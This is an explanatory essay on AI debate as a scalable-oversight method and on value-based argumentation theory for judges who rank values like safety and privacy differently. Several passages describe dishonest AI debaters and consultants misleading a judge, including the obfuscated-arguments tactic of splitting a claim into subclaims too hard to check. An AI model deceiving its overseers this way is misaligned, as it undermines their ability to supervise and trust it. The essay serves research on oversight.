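# AI debate as an oversight method when judges rank values differently

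## The debate game and the single judge it assumes

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and the training process rewards that debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method while at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or work faster than their supervisors.

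Most of the theory of debate and nearly all of the experiments concern questions with one correct answer, but many decisions people want help with don't have one. Two judges may agree on every fact about a proposal and still reach different verdicts because one cares most about safety and the other about privacy. It is much less clear what debate does in such cases, or whether a different protocol would do better. Value-based argumentation, a formal theory in which the force of an argument depends on how its audience ranks the values at stake, offers a way to work this out.

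### Why an overseer would need a debate

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the people can tell good outputs from bad ones. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said he is bad at gymnastics but can recognise a graceful flip when he sees one. On other tasks, an answer can look fine but have a flaw where the reader would never think to look.

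Misplaced commas in legal documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a model that drafts contracts needs feedback on every passage. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that paying experts to read a whole contract to produce a single training label is prohibitively expensive.

Debate is meant to reduce how much a human judge has to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater that writes a large change to a piece of software while a second debater reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer objects to one step that calls an outside library, and the final question is which version of that library the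 live system runs. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

### The game

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
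5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The running example is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had instead switched her answer to Hawaii, she should have lost, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument and doesn't list everything relevant to the choice. The hope is that when both sides play well, they end up on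 the line that matters.

The debate game is zero-sum so that each debater has a reason to expose the other's lies. If they shared a payoff, they could settle on lies that fit together. The designers can't reward both debaters when both are honest, because they have no prior definition of honesty.

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies is easy to beat, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treated this as an empirical claim to be checked in each setting, and their own evidence was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying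 one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

Problems with the claim have since emerged even on purely factual questions. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both sides know there is a flaw. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which came up in early experiments with human debaters. The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues mitigates it by having one debater split the question into subclaims and the other only assign each subclaim a probability. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments that depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

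A verdict matters mainly as training data. Developers would have copies of a model debate each other repeatedly and reinforce whatever wins, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model, a reward predictor, on a sample of human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, which reflects whatever the judges tended to reward.

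### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Experimenters remove the second debater to test whether it adds anything. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and a coin flip determines whether it is the right one. The judge questions the consultant before deciding. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one system that knows more and may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy is also close to how people use chatbots, where a person gets one answer from one model and decides whether to accept it.

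Michael and colleagues had people play every role. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and the judge could see only the arguments and short verified quotations from the story. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

One complaint about this baseline is that forcing a consultant to argue for a falsehood makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. In open consultancy, the model defends its own answer instead. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared open consultancy with a form of debate in which a critic may agree or disagree with the proposed answer. They used programming and logic puzzles, with weaker models as judges. Debate improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings of debater and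 judge and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

All these results are rates of correct verdicts, so the experimenters needed an answer key before they could start.

### The judge as a function

Irving and colleagues also asked what debate could achieve in principle. To study this, they replaced the human judge with a function, H, that takes the question and the debaters' statements and returns 1 or 0. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

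With no debaters, the judge just computes H(q) for a question q, and the method can answer only what the judge could have answered alone. With one debater, who supplies an answer or a proof x, the judge computes H(q,x). That covers questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Now add an opponent. Alice picks x to make H return 1, and Bob, having seen x, picks y to make it return 0. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

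*there is an x such that for all y, H(q,x,y) = 1.*

In the vacation example, x is a destination, y is a rival destination, and H returns 1 if the judge likes x at least as much as y. If Alice names a destination that isn't the judge's favourite, Bob names one the judge likes more and wins. So two statements are enough to find the best destination out of thousands, although the judge has compared only one pair.

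Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. The theorem is that every such problem has a fast judge for which perfect play gives the right answer.

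Counting primes shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below an enormous number, and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test that one number. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start, because then Bob has no winning reply.

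Later work has made the result more precise. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, for a class of problems closely related to PSPACE, the number of times the judge has to consult the transcript grows only as the logarithm of the question's size. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the judge ask yes-or-no questions of an oracle, a black box that represents human judgement. In one version the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and in another its answers are partly random.

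None of this work includes a second judge who might disagree with the first. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error", and it also treats them as a single judge. The random oracle is a reasonable model of a person who wavers, but it doesn't represent judges who rank values differently, because its answers are independent draws, whereas someone who puts privacy first will do so on one question after another.

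### Wrong about a fact, or different about values

Suppose that Ruth and Daniel are deciding whether to put a camera in their elderly mother's kitchen. Daniel objects because he thinks it sends its pictures to the manufacturer, but it actually stores them on a card inside the camera, as the manual states. Debate was designed for cases like this, where the judge is wrong about a fact that can be checked. A debater can change Daniel's verdict by pointing him to the right page, and an opponent who insists that the camera does send the pictures runs a serious risk of being caught.

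Now suppose Ruth and Daniel have both read the manual. They agree that the camera would catch a fall within seconds and would film their mother all day. Ruth says yes to the camera because she ranks safety above privacy. Daniel ranks them the other way and says no, and neither has made a mistake that a debater could point out.

In the notation above, let x be the argument that the camera will catch a fall and y the reply that it will film her all day. Ruth's function returns 1 for that exchange and Daniel's returns 0, though the words are the same and both debaters have told the truth. If x is the best argument available for the camera, Alice wins by recommending it when Ruth is the judge and loses when Daniel is. The PSPACE theorem survives this, because it applies to each judge separately. But its proof starts from a problem and picks an H to fit. In practice the person comes first, and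 whoever judges the debate settles which problem the debate solves. The central claim doesn't help either, since it is about lies and there are none here. (Debate could still be useful to Ruth and Daniel, by clearing away false claims about the camera before they get to the part they really disagree on.)

In the vacation example, the judge is also the only traveller, so it is fine for H to contain that person's taste for warm weather. The example therefore does not show the difficulty.

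### What the founders said about values

Irving and colleagues wrote that one could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They listed experiments on value judgement among the work still to do, asking whether debate gives good results on moral questions when the judge is biased. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, called for the same experiments. A biased judge is one who departs from an answer that a better judge would give, so the remedies they considered, such as training judges or taking a majority vote, are meant to correct errors, and Daniel's ranking of privacy over safety isn't obviously an error.

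Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, came closer to the issue. They wrote mainly about aligning an AI system with one person's values, because that is hard enough already, though they said the group case still matters. Their target was what a person would conclude with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even then. They cited work by Graham and colleagues that traces political differences to how people weigh basic moral considerations, and suggested that similar analysis could help predict where disagreement will last. They also warned that facts and values are hard to separate, so real disputes will seldom divide as neatly as the one about the camera.

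Assuming a single H seems more awkward at the scale they had in mind. They could not rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of people for millions of short interactions, including judging debates. A reward predictor trained on those verdicts would learn from both people like Ruth and people like Daniel.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that an experiment testing debate on such questions still needs some source of truth. His example was two résumés that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race. Experimenters can know that the name shouldn't decide who gets an interview without knowing whether the applicant deserves one. This is a sensible test of whether debate can correct a prejudice, but it works because nearly everyone accepts the norm. When the judges' own norms conflict, experimenters have no accepted answer to score the verdict against. For those cases,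 the founders mostly hoped that a debater could win by admitting ignorance, or that the system could fall back on inaction.

Later work has largely focused on factual questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research assistant is safe, in a domain that "excludes questions that involve (some notion of) value judgements". *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that experiments had mainly used datasets with an established right answer, and studies subjective questions instead. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), existing experiments had used a single judge for each debate.

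## How a ranking of values decides which arguments stand

Ruth and Daniel consider the same arguments about the kitchen camera and differ only in how they weigh them. Value-based argumentation separates the arguments from the weighing. It first sets out the arguments as a graph, with an arrow from each argument to every argument it attacks. It then uses a person's ranking of values to decide which attacks succeed.

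### Attack graphs

The graphs come from Dung (1995). *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* defines an argumentation framework as a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is the set of attacks among them. Whether to accept an argument depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on the arguments' content.

An attack isn't fatal if something answers it. Four definitions make this precise:

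- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of the set attacks that attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

A preferred extension is a position that someone could hold without contradiction and defend against every attack in the graph. Every framework has at least one, although it may be empty. If x attacks y and y attacks z, the only preferred extension is {x, z}, because nothing attacks x, and x attacks the only argument that attacks z.

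Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between two arguments that attack each other. "The camera will catch a fall" is a reason for the camera and "the camera will film her all day" is a reason against it, so each attacks the other and defends itself by attacking back. This produces two preferred extensions with one argument in each, and the theory classes both as defensible. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), accepts this result when the dispute is about an unknown fact, since someone has to go and find out. Ruth and Daniel have already checked the facts, so they can't settle their dispute that way.

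### Perelman's audience

Bench-Capon found the missing element in the work of Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher with a background in law. *The New Rhetoric* (1969), which Perelman wrote with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, treats an argument as addressed to a particular audience, whose agreement depends partly on the values the speaker appeals to. According to *Values 1*, a dictionary entry on the book, Perelman concluded that logic deals with judgements of truth and so can't supply rules for judgements of value. Perelman turned instead to Aristotle's writings on how people justify reasonable choices. When people disagree about a decision, Perelman later wrote, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation".

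In Bench-Capon's example, one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Like Ruth and Daniel, the two sides may agree on the facts and differ only over which value matters more.

In the formal model, an audience is an ordering of values. This is a narrow reading of Perelman, who also had in mind disputes about what a value means, which rule applies and how to interpret the facts. Bench-Capon assumes that everyone accepts all the values as worth promoting and that people differ only in how they rank them.

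### The framework and the rule for defeat

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts, ⟨A, R, V, val, P⟩:

- A is a finite set of arguments.
- R is the set of attacks. No argument attacks itself.
- V is a set of values, such as safety and privacy.
- val is a function that labels each argument with the one value that accepting it would promote or protect.
- P is the set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of V.

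The notation v ≻ w means that value v ranks above value w. The ranking is strict, so no value ranks above itself, and transitive, so if u ≻ v and v ≻ w, then u ≻ w. Three values can be ranked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and five values in 120.

The rule for defeat is:

*x defeats y, for a given ranking, exactly when x attacks y and val(y) does not rank above val(x).*

An attack therefore fails only when its target promotes a value ranked above the attacker's, so an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. Daniel ranks privacy above safety, so for him the argument about filming defeats the argument about falls, but not vice versa. For Ruth, only the argument about falls defeats the other. The definitions of conflict-free set, defence and preferred extension stay the same except that "defeats" replaces "attacks", which makes each of them relative to a ranking.

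Bench-Capon handles facts by adding a value, *fact*, that every audience has to rank first. Otherwise Daniel could dismiss the manual's account of where the camera stores its pictures just by ranking privacy above fact, which would be wishful thinking.

### Why there is only one answer

A ranking removes the deadlock as long as every cycle of attacks contains at least two values. In any such cycle, some argument with the lowest-ranked value must attack an argument with a different value. The target's value ranks higher, so the attack fails and the cycle breaks. Every cycle breaks this way, so the remaining defeats contain no cycles.

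The following procedure then finds the accepted arguments:

1. Delete every attack that fails under the ranking.
2. Accept every argument that no remaining argument defeats.
3. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
4. Set these arguments aside and go back to step 2, until none are left.

There is always an argument to accept at step 2. If an argument is defeated, one can move to an argument that defeats it, and repeat. In a finite graph without cycles, this must end at an argument that nothing defeats. The steps also involve no choices, because an undefeated argument belongs to every preferred extension and whatever it defeats belongs to none, so there is only one preferred extension. Bench-Capon shows that the procedure takes time proportional to the number of attacks. In Dung's graphs, by contrast, deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete,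 which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large graphs.

This result depends on two conditions, and both can fail in practice. One is that the ranking has no ties. If Ruth came to think safety and privacy mattered equally, both attacks would succeed and the deadlock would return.

There must also be no cycle of attacks among arguments that carry the same value. Bench-Capon regards such a cycle as a sign of flawed reasoning, which seems too strong. In *Value-based Argumentation* (2021), Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through a British policy debate about how to reduce road deaths. Speed cameras would save lives, and so would educating drivers. The proposals are alternatives, so the arguments for them attack each other, and both arguments carry the value of life. Neither side's reasoning is flawed, but no ranking of values can decide between them.

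### Should a city install street cameras?

Four arguments bear on the question, labelled with the values of safety (S), privacy (P) and economy (E):

- **a** (S): Cameras cut violent crime.
- **b** (P): Cameras record everyone's movements.
- **c** (P): The city deletes the footage after a day.
- **d** (E): The deletion system costs too much.

Arguments a and b attack each other. Argument c attacks b, since footage that soon disappears threatens privacy less, and d attacks c.

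Without the values, Dung's definitions do not settle the decision. Nothing attacks d, so d stands and c, which d attacks, is rejected. Since a and b attack each other, there are two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}.

For a judge with the ranking P ≻ S ≻ E, the attack of a on b fails because privacy outranks safety, and the attack of d on c fails because privacy outranks economy. Two attacks remain, b on a and c on b. Nothing defeats c or d, so the procedure accepts both. It then rejects b, which c defeats, and accepts a, because only b defeated it. This judge ranks privacy first and still accepts the case for cameras, because deleting the footage answers the privacy objection.

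For a judge who ranks the values E ≻ P ≻ S, the attack of a on b fails again, but d now defeats c. The procedure accepts d and rejects c. Nothing then defeats b, so the procedure accepts b and rejects a.

The six rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Attacks that fail | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| S ≻ P ≻ E | b on a, d on c | a, c, d | b |
| S ≻ E ≻ P | b on a | a, d | b, c |
| P ≻ S ≻ E | a on b, d on c | a, c, d | b |
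| P ≻ E ≻ S | a on b, d on c | a, c, d | b |
| E ≻ S ≻ P | b on a | a, d | b, c |
| E ≻ P ≻ S | a on b | b, d | a, c |

Argument a stands under five rankings and b under one. For a to fall, b must defeat it, which requires P ≻ S, and c must fall, which requires E ≻ P, because c would otherwise defeat b. Only E ≻ P ≻ S meets both conditions. I would not have guessed that the one judge to reject the cameras ranks money first, or that the deciding argument is about the price of the deletion system and doesn't attack a.

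A ranking can also help an argument. Neither of Dung's preferred extensions contained c, but c stands under the three rankings that put privacy above economy. Ties between values can still leave the outcome undecided. A judge who puts economy first and can't choose between safety and privacy gets the same two extensions as before, {a, d} and {b, d}. If the same judge puts economy last, c defeats b and the tie makes no difference.

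### More than one value, and how much of it

The model gives each argument a single value, but arguments often promote more than one. Suppose that b promotes safety as well as privacy, because a stalker could get hold of the recordings. It is then unclear whether b defeats a for a judge with S ≻ P, because the ranking doesn't determine how to compare arguments with several values. If only an argument's highest value counts, a and b rank equally and defeat each other. If values add up, b is stronger, because it promotes both safety and privacy while a promotes only safety.

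Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, raise this problem and regard simple fixes, such as going by the highest value, as ad hoc. They treat "safety ranks above privacy" as a statement about two groups of arguments, and it can mean at least three things:

- Every safety argument is preferred to every privacy argument.
- At least one safety argument is preferred to every privacy argument.
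- Every safety argument is preferred to at least one privacy argument.

An algorithm then turns such statements into an ordering of all the arguments. An optimistic version places each argument as high as the statements allow, and a pessimistic version places it as low as they allow. The two can disagree, as in an example where three arguments A, B and C promote different values, B and C attack each other, and the only stated preference is for A's value over B's. The optimistic version puts C level with A, so C defeats B, and A and C stand. The pessimistic version puts C level with B, so the dispute between B and C stays unresolved and only A stands. The extension can therefore represent more kinds of argument, but someone has to choose between the two versions, and that choice has nothing to do with the judge's values.

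A ranking also ignores amounts. Under S ≻ P, a defeats b whether the cameras prevent one assault a year or a thousand. Baroni, Fellin and colleagues, in *A Vector-Based Extension of Value-Based Argumentation for Public Interest Communication* (2024), replace the single label with a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each value, for how far the argument relies on it. Each audience has a similar list for how important it considers each value. With n values, the impact of an argument x on an audience is

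*impact(x) = √[ (1/n) × Σⱼ (wⱼ × xⱼ)² ],*

where xⱼ is the degree to which x relies on value j and wⱼ is the importance of that value to the audience. An attack succeeds if the attacker's impact is at least as great as the target's.

Suppose a judge gives safety an importance of 0.9 and privacy 0.8. If the cameras would cut crime only modestly, argument a might score 0.5 on safety, while argument b scores 0.9 on privacy. With three values to consider, a has an impact of about 0.26 and b about 0.42. So b defeats a, although the judge considers safety more important. This seems closer to how a sensible person would decide.

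The vector model also keeps most of the single-answer result. An argument can't defeat one with greater impact, so a cycle of defeats is possible only if all the arguments in it have exactly the same impact.

The numbers this model needs would be hard to obtain. Baroni and colleagues illustrate it with made-up figures for a campaign promoting a greener diet. An opponent objects that veganism may be unhealthy, and the campaign replies that many nutrition experts disagree. For one audience, the reply has an impact of 0.196 against the objection's 0.190, and defeats it. For the other, the figures are 0.172 and 0.176, and the reply fails. A judge can at least state a plain ranking, though it is cruder, while people's values probably can't be measured accurately enough to trust differences this small.

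### When an outranked attacker still stands

Under three of the six rankings, the accepted arguments include both c and d, even though d attacks c. The city deletes its footage after a day, and it also accepts that the deletion system costs too much. In Dung's original theory, no acceptable position could contain both an argument and its attacker. The value-based model permits this because it disregards failed attacks.

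Bench-Capon defends this outcome with the tax example in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), which introduced the model. Someone who wants higher taxes can agree that it is right to reward enterprise, but not at the expense of equality. On this view, accepting an argument means granting that it gives a good reason, and good reasons can conflict. This defense works if d means that the deletion system is expensive, because a council can grant that and pay anyway. It works less well if d means that the system isn't worth its price, because the council would then be buying something it had judged not worth the money. Whoever sets out the arguments therefore has to word each one as a reason for or against a choice, not as a verdict on what to choose.

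Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument "ineffective" if, like d, it is undefeated but the decision goes against it. Such an argument can still affect the outcome. In their road safety example, speed cameras and driver education are tied if life ranks above both civil liberties and the budget. They would then choose education, because cameras intrude on privacy and education does not. Privacy ranks too low to defeat the case for cameras, but it can break the tie.

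Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation* (2018), note that when an argument is preferred to its attacker, existing approaches either ignore the attack, as Bench-Capon does, or reverse it, so that the preferred argument defeats its attacker. They propose instead ignoring the preference and letting the attack succeed.

The choice of rule matters for the street cameras. If failed attacks are reversed, c defeats d whenever privacy ranks above economy, so c and d no longer stand together. Argument a still stands under five rankings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that reversal treats an argument that has only been outranked as if it had been refuted. If instead d's one-way attack on c always succeeds, while the ranking still settles the mutual attack between a and b, then c falls under every ranking and only a can defeat b. Argument a stands under the three rankings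 with S ≻ P, and b stands under the other three. The five-to-one result therefore depends on letting a concern for privacy protect c from an objection about money.

### Do people weigh arguments this way?

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (Bodanza and Freidin, 2023) reports four experiments with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, who had no background in logic or argumentation theory. Earlier experiments had tested Dung's graphs, with mixed results. The paper cites Rahwan and colleagues, who found that people accept an argument again once another argument defeats its attacker, but with less confidence than if it had never been attacked.

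The first two experiments used a story that Bench-Capon had analysed. Martina, a diabetic, has lost her insulin and is about to fall into a coma. She enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic and is out, and uses Carla's insulin. The students read four arguments:

- **A:** Martina may do this because her life depends on it.
- **B:** She may not, because it infringes Carla's property.
- **C:** She may if she replaces the insulin afterwards.
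- **D:** She doesn't have to replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

In Bench-Capon's graph, D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A. Nothing attacks D, so it should stand under any ranking. But only 1% of the 64 students in the first experiment and 4% of the 62 in the second counted it among the winning arguments.

Part of the explanation may be that the students had a different graph in mind. When the second group could add a missing argument, 19 of them wrote something, and 11 of those either objected to D or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla's life would be in danger if she ran out. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, note that arguments often have unstated premises or conclusions, which people fill in differently. In the street camera example, a judge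 might likewise assume, without saying so, that the cameras cost too much, which is an economy argument that attacks argument a. Argument a would then stand under only the three rankings that put safety above economy.

The students didn't agree with Bench-Capon about the labels either. Bench-Capon assigns C to property, because replacing the insulin respects Carla's rights. In the first experiment, one student chose property alone, 38% chose life alone and 31% chose both. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) proposes a formal language for arguing about which values an argument promotes, which would at least make such differences explicit.

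Bodanza and Freidin also compared the model with a much simpler rule, that people accept the arguments promoting the value they prefer and ignore the attacks. In the first experiment, the model correctly predicted about 70% of the students' choices and the simple rule 72%. In the second, the figures were 69% and 63%, so on this evidence neither is clearly the better predictor.

The third experiment tested the model more directly. Its 56 participants read an argument that X should be convicted because the evidence shows X was responsible, and then an objection that the evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used. The objection attacks the case for conviction and nothing attacks the objection, so the model predicts that everyone will accept the objection, and that those who rank evidence above legality will accept both arguments. But 45% chose only the case for conviction, 27% chose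 only the objection and 14% chose both.

The most informative group is the 27 students who labelled the arguments as expected and ranked evidence at least as high as legality. The model fitted six of them (22%). The researchers' rival hypothesis, that people still see a conflict and reject the outranked attacker, fitted 23 (85%). The 85% somewhat overstates support for the rival hypothesis, because it counts anyone who accepted at most one argument, including five students who had no preference between the values and chose the objection, as the model predicts. The nine students who ranked evidence strictly first allow a clearer comparison. Eight accepted only the case for conviction, and one accepted both arguments.

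A result from nine people and one scenario is weak evidence. The students could also choose both arguments, but asking which argument they would accept "as the winner" may have discouraged them from doing so. Still, a judge in an AI debate also has to name a winner, so the result is relevant even if the wording influenced it.

In the fourth experiment, 74 students read two versions of a criminal case with the same pattern of attacks, one for acquittal and the other for conviction. Nobody chose exactly the set of arguments that the model predicted. About 20% changed their relative ranking of evidence and legality between the two versions, and the changes tended to favour the accused. The sample was too small to establish a framing effect, but the results suggest that a judge's ranking may not stay fixed from one question to the next.

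Bodanza and Freidin don't think their results invalidate the model as a standard of good reasoning, since it describes an idealised audience that can set aside its biases and any unspoken arguments. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to work out what a ranking of values supports, but it helps less in predicting what real judges will do. If real judges followed the simple rule, those who put safety first would choose a, those who put privacy first would choose b and c, and those who put economy first would choose d. Only judges who put safety first would then accept the case for the cameras, so it would succeed under two of the six rankings instead of five.

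## Conclusions that hold under every ranking of values

In the street camera example, argument d stands under all six rankings, a under five, c under three and b under one. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively accepted* if it stands under every ranking of the values, and *subjectively accepted* if it stands under at least one. An argument that stands under none is *indefensible*. So d is objectively accepted, while a, b and c are only subjectively accepted. (Bench-Capon's 2002 paper uses "subjectively acceptable" more narrowly, for arguments that stand under some rankings but not all.)

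An argument is "objectively" accepted if people who agree on the arguments and the attacks can't reject it by reordering their values. This doesn't make it true or morally right. If the case for a kitchen camera were objectively accepted, Ruth and Daniel would both accept it as judges, as long as they reasoned as the model describes.

### What it takes to stand under every ranking

An argument with no attackers stands under every ranking of values. If an argument x has an attacker y, the attack succeeds for any judge who ranks y's value first, because x's value can't rank above y's. For this judge, x can stand only if something defeats y, and only an argument with the same value as y can do that. Every objection to an objectively accepted argument must therefore have a rebuttal that appeals to the same value as the objection. For example, if a judge puts privacy first, the fact that the city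 deletes the footage answers a privacy objection to cameras, but the fact that cameras prevent assaults doesn't.

In the street camera example, c is a rebuttal of this kind to b, but d defeats c for judges who rank economy above privacy. If the deletion system were free, d would disappear and c would defeat b under every ranking. Argument a would then be objectively accepted, and b would be indefensible.

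By the same reasoning, an argument x can be indefensible (rejected under every ranking) only if another argument with the same value attacks it. If none does, a judge who ranks that value first accepts x, because only another argument with that value can defeat x for that judge.

An argument can be accepted under every ranking of values even if the rebuttal that defends it is not. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example about a city development project, with arguments based on sustainability, economics and traffic. One traffic argument has a single attacker, a sustainability argument, which a second sustainability argument rebuts. The rebuttal fails only when traffic ranks above economics and economics above sustainability. But then traffic also ranks above sustainability, so the attack fails even without the rebuttal,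 and the traffic argument is objectively accepted, meaning accepted under every ranking.

### Cycles with two values

Many disputes come down to two values, and for these Bench-Capon has more exact results. Call a run of arguments with the same value, each attacking the next, a *chain*. If the first argument in a chain stands, the second falls, the third stands, and so on. The last argument of the chain then attacks the first argument of the next chain. In a cycle of attacks with exactly two values, the outcome for each chain depends on the length of the chain before it:

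- If the preceding chain has an even number of arguments, the first, third and later odd-numbered arguments are objectively accepted, and the even-numbered ones are indefensible.
- If the preceding chain has an odd number of arguments, the odd-numbered arguments stand when their own value ranks first, and the even-numbered ones stand when the other value does.

The smallest interesting case has one safety argument, s, and two privacy arguments, p₁ and p₂, where s attacks p₁, p₁ attacks p₂, and p₂ attacks s. If safety ranks first, the attack from p₂ on s fails, so s stands. If privacy ranks first, the attack from s on p₁ fails, so p₁ stands and defeats p₂, the only argument attacking s. Since s stands under both rankings, it is objectively accepted. Without values, Dung's definitions accept nothing in this cycle, because each argument attacks the one that would defend it. Labelling the arguments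 with values therefore lets judges who rank those values differently agree on s. Every cycle with two values and an odd number of arguments contains at least one objectively accepted argument.

Two judges who rank two values differently may or may not accept any of the same arguments in a cycle of four. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* compares two such cycles, which have the same judges and two arguments for each value, and differ only in the order of the attacks. If the values alternate around the cycle, each judge accepts the two arguments for their preferred value, so they accept none in common. If the arguments for the same value are next to each other, both judges accept the first argument of each pair.

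With three or more values, one has to look more than one chain back. In the street camera example, c and b form an even chain, which would protect a if there were only two values, but d lies behind them and brings in economy. The search can stop as soon as a value repeats, because an attack from further back can matter only if each new value along the way ranks above the one before.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

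The story of Martina's insulin, which Bodanza and Freidin used in their experiments, is a version of a case that Bench-Capon took from the legal theorists Coleman and Christie. In the original, the diabetic who takes Carla's insulin to avoid a coma is called Hal. Bench-Capon's 2003 paper builds up the dispute one step at a time, starting with versions of the four arguments that the students read:

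- **A** (life): Hal may use Carla's property to save his life.
- **B** (property): It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights.
- **C** (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed them.
- **D** (life): Hal need not compensate her, since nobody should die because they are poor.
- **E** (property): Poverty is no defence for theft.
- **F** (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life.
- **G** (fact): Carla has plenty of insulin.

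B and F attack A, C attacks B and F, D attacks C, E attacks D, A attacks E, and G attacks F. Adding the arguments in stages gives these results:

| Arguments in play | Accepted if life ≻ property | Accepted if property ≻ life | Objectively accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D | A, D |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E | E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G | A, G |

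Both rankings at first lead to the conclusion that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla, which seems to have been Coleman's view. C is based on property, as B is, so it defeats B even for someone who puts property first.

Christie's argument D makes compensation depend on the ranking, but A holds under either ranking. If life ranks first, B can't defeat A. If property ranks first, D can't defeat C, so C still defeats B. In Dung's theory, which doesn't rank values, D would defeat C, which would restore B, and B would defeat A.

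Once E and F are added, A stands only if life ranks *below* property, even though A itself appeals to the value of life. F attacks A by appealing to Carla's life, and the reply to F is C, since Carla is in no danger if Hal properly compensates her. C appeals to property, so it can defeat F only when property ranks first. Anyone who wants to defend A at this stage therefore has to accept C as well. E is the only argument accepted under both rankings, and Bench-Capon notes that it is also the one the law has adopted. Adding G removes the threat to Carla, so A is objectively accepted again.

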